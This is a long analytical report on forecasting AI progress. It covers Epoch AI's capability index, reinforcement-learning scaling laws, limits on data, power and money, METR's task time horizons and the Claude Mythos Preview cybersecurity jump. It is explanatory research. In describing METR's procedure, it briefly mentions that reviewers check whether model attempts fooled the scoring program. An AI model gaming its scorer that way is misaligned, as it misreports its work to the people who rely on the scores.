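At its release, GPT-4.5 was 2 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models and 6 points below the trend line for reasoning models. This was a good result by the standards of the previous two years, but it looked like a failure because a better method, reasoning, had arrived five months earlier.

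A forecaster who believed the reports of a slowdown would have expected gains of at most 6 points a year. Extending the trend line for models without reasoning to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The error is almost as large as the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It found a rise of about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after. The best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the 90% interval ended in August. The early date may be a result of the fitting method, rather than a sign that something other than reasoning models started the acceleration. The table shows a step of nearly 5 points in September 2024, and a continuous line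 can only fit a step by steepening before it.

The acceleration was also less general than a chart of the industry's best scores suggests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, looks at each company separately and attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models improved at their old pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. On this view, each company got one boost when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the industry's best scores came from whichever company was ahead. The two accelerations would then reflect the same change at different companies, so they would not be separate grounds for expecting a third.

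### Eight candidate curves

Anyone can draw two lines through past data, so Epoch AI also asked which kind of curve would have forecast scores it had not yet seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight:

| Curve | Formula (t is time in years) | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Two separate lines | One for models with reasoning, one for those without | A jump and a new constant rate |
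| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that change at a date chosen by the data | A change of rate at some date |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

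The test imitates real forecasting. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting the scores of later models. It then added one more model to the data, refitted every curve and measured the errors again, repeating this until there were no models left to add. The main comparison used errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also checked whether removing a single model would change which curve predicted best, and repeated everything with four ways of choosing which models to include.

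They applied this to four measures: the ECI, METR's estimate of how long a task models can complete, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. On the first three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

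Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well as the winning curve on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The choice of curve has little effect on forecasts for the next six months but a very large effect over five years, because a straight line and a hyperbola can agree closely on past data and then diverge without limit. The winning curve also relies on hindsight, since it fits a separate line to reasoning models and no forecaster in early 2024 knew that they were a separate category.

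WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fitted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and no outside tools. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

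The three measures on which progress sped up cover mostly mathematics and programming, fields where answers can be checked and where laboratories have concentrated their efforts. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much. The result is strong evidence that reasoning models changed the trend in those two fields, but weaker evidence that intelligence in general is rising faster.

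### Scaling reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way tend to write longer chains of reasoning, try alternatives and correct their own mistakes.

The early gains from reasoning models took little additional compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pre-trained model as its ordinary chatbot V3 and released the two within a month of each other. R1 has an ECI of 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the old rate. By Epoch AI's estimates, the additional training took about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek had already used to train V3. GPT-4.5 gained 11 points over the original GPT-4, but it had two years of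 other improvements and, if Karpathy's rule is right, ten times the compute.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) asked whether developers can forecast this kind of training too. The experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). The team found that the pass rate (R) on mathematics problems kept out of training follows an S-shaped curve as compute (C) grows:

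R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 56% |
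| 1,000,000 | 60% |

The second tenfold increase adds 16 points and the third adds 4. A developer therefore needs to know the ceiling as well as the current rate of improvement. Khatri's team found that some choices of training method raise the ceiling, while many others only change how fast the model approaches it. A method that leads early can finish behind one with a higher ceiling, so a developer who looks only at the scores so far in small experiments can choose the worse method.

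The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters and correctly forecast the pass rate at 100,000. This shows that the results of reinforcement learning can be regular enough to predict, but the forecast reached only twice the compute used for the fit, compared with 1,000 times for OpenAI's programming forecast. The test problems also resembled the training problems. A ceiling for one model on one set of problems doesn't set a limit for a larger model or a wider range of problems.

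### Ord's objection about cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains will soon become very expensive. The charts OpenAI published with o1 plot accuracy on competition mathematics against the logarithm of compute. By Ord's reading, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more compute for inference, or about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

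A plausible reason reinforcement learning is so inefficient is that it provides little feedback per token. In pre-training, a model gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate tens of thousands of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

Developers could increase reinforcement learning compute enormously at first because they started from almost nothing. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the total. The next tenfold increase adds 82%, and the one after that multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's notes put o3's reinforcement learning at about a tenth of its pre-training compute, and xAI's launch slide for Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the two were about equal. If that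 is right, by mid-2025 at least one company could no longer multiply its reinforcement learning compute without greatly increasing the total, and part of the acceleration was a one-time gain.

Inference compute raises a different concern, because a company pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time someone asks a question. If each new record required much longer answers, the best-scoring systems would be too expensive for most people to use. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that longer answers probably don't explain most of the recent gains. Falling prices support that view. For example, the cost of solving an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle dropped steeply in the year after o3.

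Ord's arithmetic is sound and gives good reason not to assume that gains of 14 points a year will last indefinitely. But there has been little sign of an early slowdown so far. The best ECI score rose from 150.0 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly faster than 14 points a year. No model in Epoch AI's data beat that score in the next two months, but gaps that long between records are common.

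### Text, power and money

Scaling laws predict what more compute and data would achieve, but not how much of either will be available. The clearest physical limit is the supply of text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

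At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, some 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold to fivefold a year, they will reach that size in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on more text would use up the tokens sooner. Repeating text, adding images and video, or training on text written by models could delay that point, although repeated and low-quality text makes the loss harder to predict.

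Electricity will also be a problem if the growth continues. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Companies can build power stations, but not always in places where people will accept data centres. US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

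Money may run short before either of them. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises about 80-fold in five years. Investors will fund that only if they expect revenue to follow, so a loss of confidence could stop the growth of compute.

A shortage of text would hurt reinforcement learning less than pretraining, because reinforcement learning depends more on problems with checkable answers than on web text. A shortage of power or money would slow both kinds of training and the use of the models.

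### The AI100 report and the replies to it

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the 12-member panel for the third report, which appeared on 10 November 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the first of the report's main conclusions is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

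As Constantin summarises it, the panel thinks that developers are running short of new, high-quality text, that compute for the largest models costs too much, and that AI is "not yet paying its way". It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more in the next phase. Its view is close to what Sutskever said in 2024, and neither forecast a halt. The panel concludes that another five years at the present pace should bring as many surprises as the last five.

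OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* quotes a finding from Stanford's other regular survey, the AI Index, that AI capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". The two surveys are compatible despite seeming to disagree, because the AI Index describes how fast scores are rising and the other describes the supply of data and compute. However, some of the AI Index's evidence is weak, such as the near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified.

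Twelve days after the AI100 report, OpenAI's loss data provided more direct evidence on whether pre-training had plateaued. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast as in the years when people first said pre-training was over. Raschka took the data as confirmation that pre-training had never plateaued and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning.

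That goes a little too far, because OpenAI's main models did stay nearly level on this measure for almost three years. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it had built in the meantime. If so, the slow years came from one company's engineering difficulties, and the fast fall in 2026 is partly catching up and should not last. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

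On either explanation, the flat stretch was not evidence of a natural limit to pre-training. The AI100 panel may still be right about what comes next, since a company that has caught up on its delayed training runs will face the same shortages of text and money as everyone else. No one knows how close the loss is to the lowest value it can reach. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits in using loss to measure progress.

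Open models give a rough idea of how much progress would remain if pre-training stopped improving. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pre-training, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, especially if reinforcement learning and inference were the only ways left to improve. At 52% of the trend since 2024, ECI scores would rise about 7 points a year, slightly faster than the whole field's scores were rising before reasoning models arrived.

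## METR's time horizon: extending a trend in task length

The ECI can rank models, but it doesn't show what a gain of ten points lets a model do. METR's time horizon instead expresses ability in hours of human work. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the longest horizon was doubling about every seven months. Many people have since extrapolated that trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the New York Times compared the trend to Moore's law and that it helped persuade people to campaign for slower AI development.

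The chart is a trend over time, not a scaling law, since neither compute nor loss enters the calculation.

### From timed experts to a number of hours

The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take more than a working day. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

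1. **Time the experts.** METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one hour and four hours average to two.
2. **Run the model.** The model gets tools and attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that fooled the scoring program.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
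4. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this formula:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

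METR first put GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, records. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Two points are enough to reconstruct each model's curve:

| Human time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
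| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 81% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 61% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 33% |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is more than twice GPT-5's, but the two models are about equally reliable on tasks of under half an hour. Their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed four times out of five, are almost the same. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the long run, and it expects the same at higher success rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

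### What the hours do not mean

A two-hour horizon says nothing about how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

A two-hour time horizon also doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a user who retries a failed task will often get another failure.

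METR compares AI with a skilled newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the code could often finish sooner, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long. A task must also be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

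### The trend and its revision

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* recalculated the trend in January 2026 after changing the tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It then measured 14 models again:

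| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time barely moved, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell because the new tasks lowered the estimates for earlier models and raised them for later ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 are compatible, since their margins of error overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), but the revision shows how much the slope depends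 on the choice of tasks.

Small differences in doubling time become large differences in a forecast. Starting from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the four rates give:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| 165 days | 4.6 times | 56 hours | 258 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours | 571 hours |
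| 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

In working weeks of 40 hours, the two-year forecasts run from four weeks to 88. All four rates come from METR's own data.

### Where the measurements run out

Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports that METR first estimated the model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. In March 2026 METR found that its fitting program had wrongly included a penalty term. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to 4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to about 16 months of growth at one doubling every 131 days.

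The interval is so wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. Extending the logistic curve through those two points puts the 50% horizon at about 30 hours. If the suite has 20 eight-hour tasks, solving one more (75%) would raise the estimate to 64 hours, and solving one fewer (65%) would lower it to 18.

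The real suite also has few long tasks. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR also noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because so few of the current tasks are that long. The result is good evidence that progress had continued since Opus 4.6, but it fits every growth rate in the table above, so it doesn't help determine how fast.

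On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at work that requires judgment.

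In one of the new tasks, models design an AI evaluation, which METR researchers then score. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models did worse than people on another task, scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish, so the new tasks may not show a trend that forecasters can extend.

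Adding longer tasks may not preserve the original measure either. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained, and suggests the time horizon may eventually not be worth maintaining in its original form. Cotra adds that a team can divide a project that would take one person a month, though five people can't usefully divide the debugging of one failed test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length, with some copies managing others. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply without an equal rise in ability. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

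### Cleaner than real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have exact success criteria, while most jobs involve other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can score. METR acknowledges this limitation and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later study found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when tests score it.

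Some companies have begun to publish figures for real work. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on that work was probably about two or three hours, although by then leading models had long passed 16 hours on METR's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

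In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart are badly misleading. At 80% success, Naam finds that the time horizons people infer from particular models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Because the inferred horizons are converted from ECI scores rather than measured by METR, the conversion could account for some of the gap.

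A constant gap between the chart and real work also matters less to a forecaster than a widening one. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, a constant gap would put real work less than two years behind the chart. Naam's more serious criticism is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict.

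OpenAI's success rates at a fixed task length seem to support the trend more. If success on its internal tasks falls with length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5 or Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% amounts to about two to two and a half doublings of the time horizon in seven months, close to METR's rate.

Naam also discusses the objection that the 80% horizon might look so much worse because some tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks employees assign can't be done, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. For a model with Opus 4.5's curve, that would shorten the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to under 3, with no change in the model's ability. Nobody outside the companies knows how common impossible tasks are, so the dispute about growth on real work remains open. The data also cover only a few months.

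### Software tasks and uncertain human times

Developers have put much of their effort into programming, so a chart of programming tasks may overstate progress elsewhere. METR replies that it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The reply supports the claim that ability is growing exponentially in more than one field, but it doesn't support treating the headline number of hours as a general measure of intelligence.

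The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had measured times. Yet errors in the human times needn't affect the doubling time. If every human time were twice the true figure, every horizon would also be doubled, and the trend line would move up without getting steeper.

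ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, which could change the slope.

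*How to game the METR plot* raises another objection, questioning whether a logistic function of task length suits the data. Nguyen and Fithian built an alternative model in which difficulty can rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. It predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method. They estimate that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

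Part of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through a range of task lengths where gains are easier. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), doubling every 82 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), doubling about every 110 days. Each doubling time is based on only two models, whose horizons have wide margins of error, so the slowdown could be noise. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

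### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Many things grow exponentially at first and then level off, following an S-shaped curve. METR's original paper compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, and the exponential fitted much better. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because the data show no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential.

In an invented example, three horizons start at one hour and initially double every six months. One has a ceiling of 100 hours, one has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and one has none:

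| Years | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.9 hours | 4.0 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 14 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 39 hours | 60 hours | 64 hours |
| 4 | 72 hours | 204 hours | 256 hours |
| 5 | 91 hours | 506 hours | 1,024 hours |

For the first two years, no realistic measurement could tell them apart. Even in the third year, all three values would fall inside the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6. METR is right that a ceiling fitted to such data would be close to arbitrary, but this isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. METR could also have missed a slowdown beyond 16 hours, because the suite became unreliable at that point.

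### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, paid a group of them to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their central prediction for the best score in June 2022 was 12.7%. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, chose the most common answer from many attempts. It reached 50.3%, about the level the forecasters had expected in 2025. The forecasters had underestimated how much these kinds of changes in method could raise scores.

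METR's long-run trend also underestimated progress over the following year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, and doubling that every 196 days gives 3.4 hours for February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

People who expected a sharp acceleration overestimated progress, and their errors were larger. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* read the curve as putting the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5, which had the longest 50% horizon METR had reported by then, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. According to another commenter, the scenario also required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about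 75%. The record was still below 85% in February 2026.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that there had been reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring 50% horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate but without any very large jump.

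On 14 January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra forecast the time horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra set the median at 24 because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra also no longer saw a solid trend that could rule out the full automation of AI research within the year, but put the probability of that at only 10%.

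A time horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to 38 hours by 31 December if it doubled every 196 days, and to 156 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Cotra's original median forecast was therefore too low even at the slowest of METR's rates, unless the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high. If that model's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the slowest rate gives 17 hours, and the forecast could still have been about right. METR's task suite has too few long tasks to determine whether the estimate was too high.

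## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump above the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so skilled at attacking software, the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their own programs. METR's tasks were too short to measure it properly, but other tests were more informative. On a combined index of cybersecurity tests, it was about seven months ahead of trend. On a general index that included other companies' models, it was only a month or two ahead. A forecaster who had extended the general trend would have come close to the model's overall score but badly underestimated the cybersecurity skill it was best known for.

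Anthropic's general index showed a larger jump, which could have come from a single good model or marked the start of faster progress. In November, after eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. If that is right, extending a past trend is riskier than usual, because better models change how fast the next ones improve.

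### From rare successes to frequent ones

An exploit is an input or program that uses a software flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned known browser flaws into working exploits far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, which succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

Smooth progress could produce a change like that. Suppose Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 400 attempts, or 0.5% of the time. Under the formula OpenAI used for GPT-4's programming score, an advance that halves the negative logarithm of the success rate raises it to 7%, and a second raises it to 27%. With only two successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.8%, but even that range gives a forecast of 16% to 37% after two advances. The bigger difficulty is that a trend in general ability doesn't show how many such advances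 the next model will bring.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerated some of the change, as it did with arithmetic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis of public test results, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt, and the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was only slightly above trend.

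Scoring doesn't fully explain the jump, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists ExploitBench among the tests on which Mythos Preview made a big jump, even though that test, a set of 41 real flaws, gives partial credit for 16 levels of progress towards full control.

### Seven months ahead, or less than one

Epoch AI used a modified version of its ECI method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, then drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

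A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cybersecurity results then available and estimated that the model was only 0.75 months ahead. Even the top of its range, 2.6 months, was just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. The May analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, so its scores wouldn't show a large difference between two strong models. Epoch AI's index also included ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder tests released since the first comparisons. Some outside evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better, although its interval is wide because few models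 have taken the hard tests.

The jump was also narrower than a general gain in cybersecurity, because most of the tests in the index measure how well a model exploits flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This rise may not reflect a leap in the ability to find flaws, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

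The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking code, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even within one field, a model can jump above the trend in one ability and perhaps stay close to it in a related one.

### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, using a similar method but different benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's description, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the ECI and about 152.5 on the AECI.

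To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to its best scores over time and divides the second slope by the first. The result, which it calls the slope ratio, depends heavily on where the first line ends. Anthropic published the ratio for more than one breakpoint:

| Line breaks at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
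| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two rows describe the same models, but moving the break by less than three months more than doubles the ratio, because the second line has less time to reach Mythos Preview's score.

A simplified case shows how strong the effect is. A company's models gain 15 points a year, and then one model lands 6 points above the line. If the second slope runs from the break straight to that model, the ratio depends only on how long before the model the break falls:

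| Break before the new model | Points per year after the break | Slope ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 21 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 27 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 33 | 2.2 |
| 2 months | 51 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 87 | 5.8 |

Someone who chooses the break after seeing the jump can get almost any answer. Only one model is above the line, so the ratio also can't show whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a lasting change in speed.

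The next models gave mixed evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the old line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 is a cheaper model that did not set a record, so it was a weak test of whether the leading models were improving faster. By November, with several more models in the data, METR's chart showed Anthropic's best scores rising by about 29 points a year, almost exactly the rate from the earlier breakpoint and less than half the rate from the later one. Extending the steeper line from April to the end of October would have overestimated the best score by about 20 points.

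### Other companies' models

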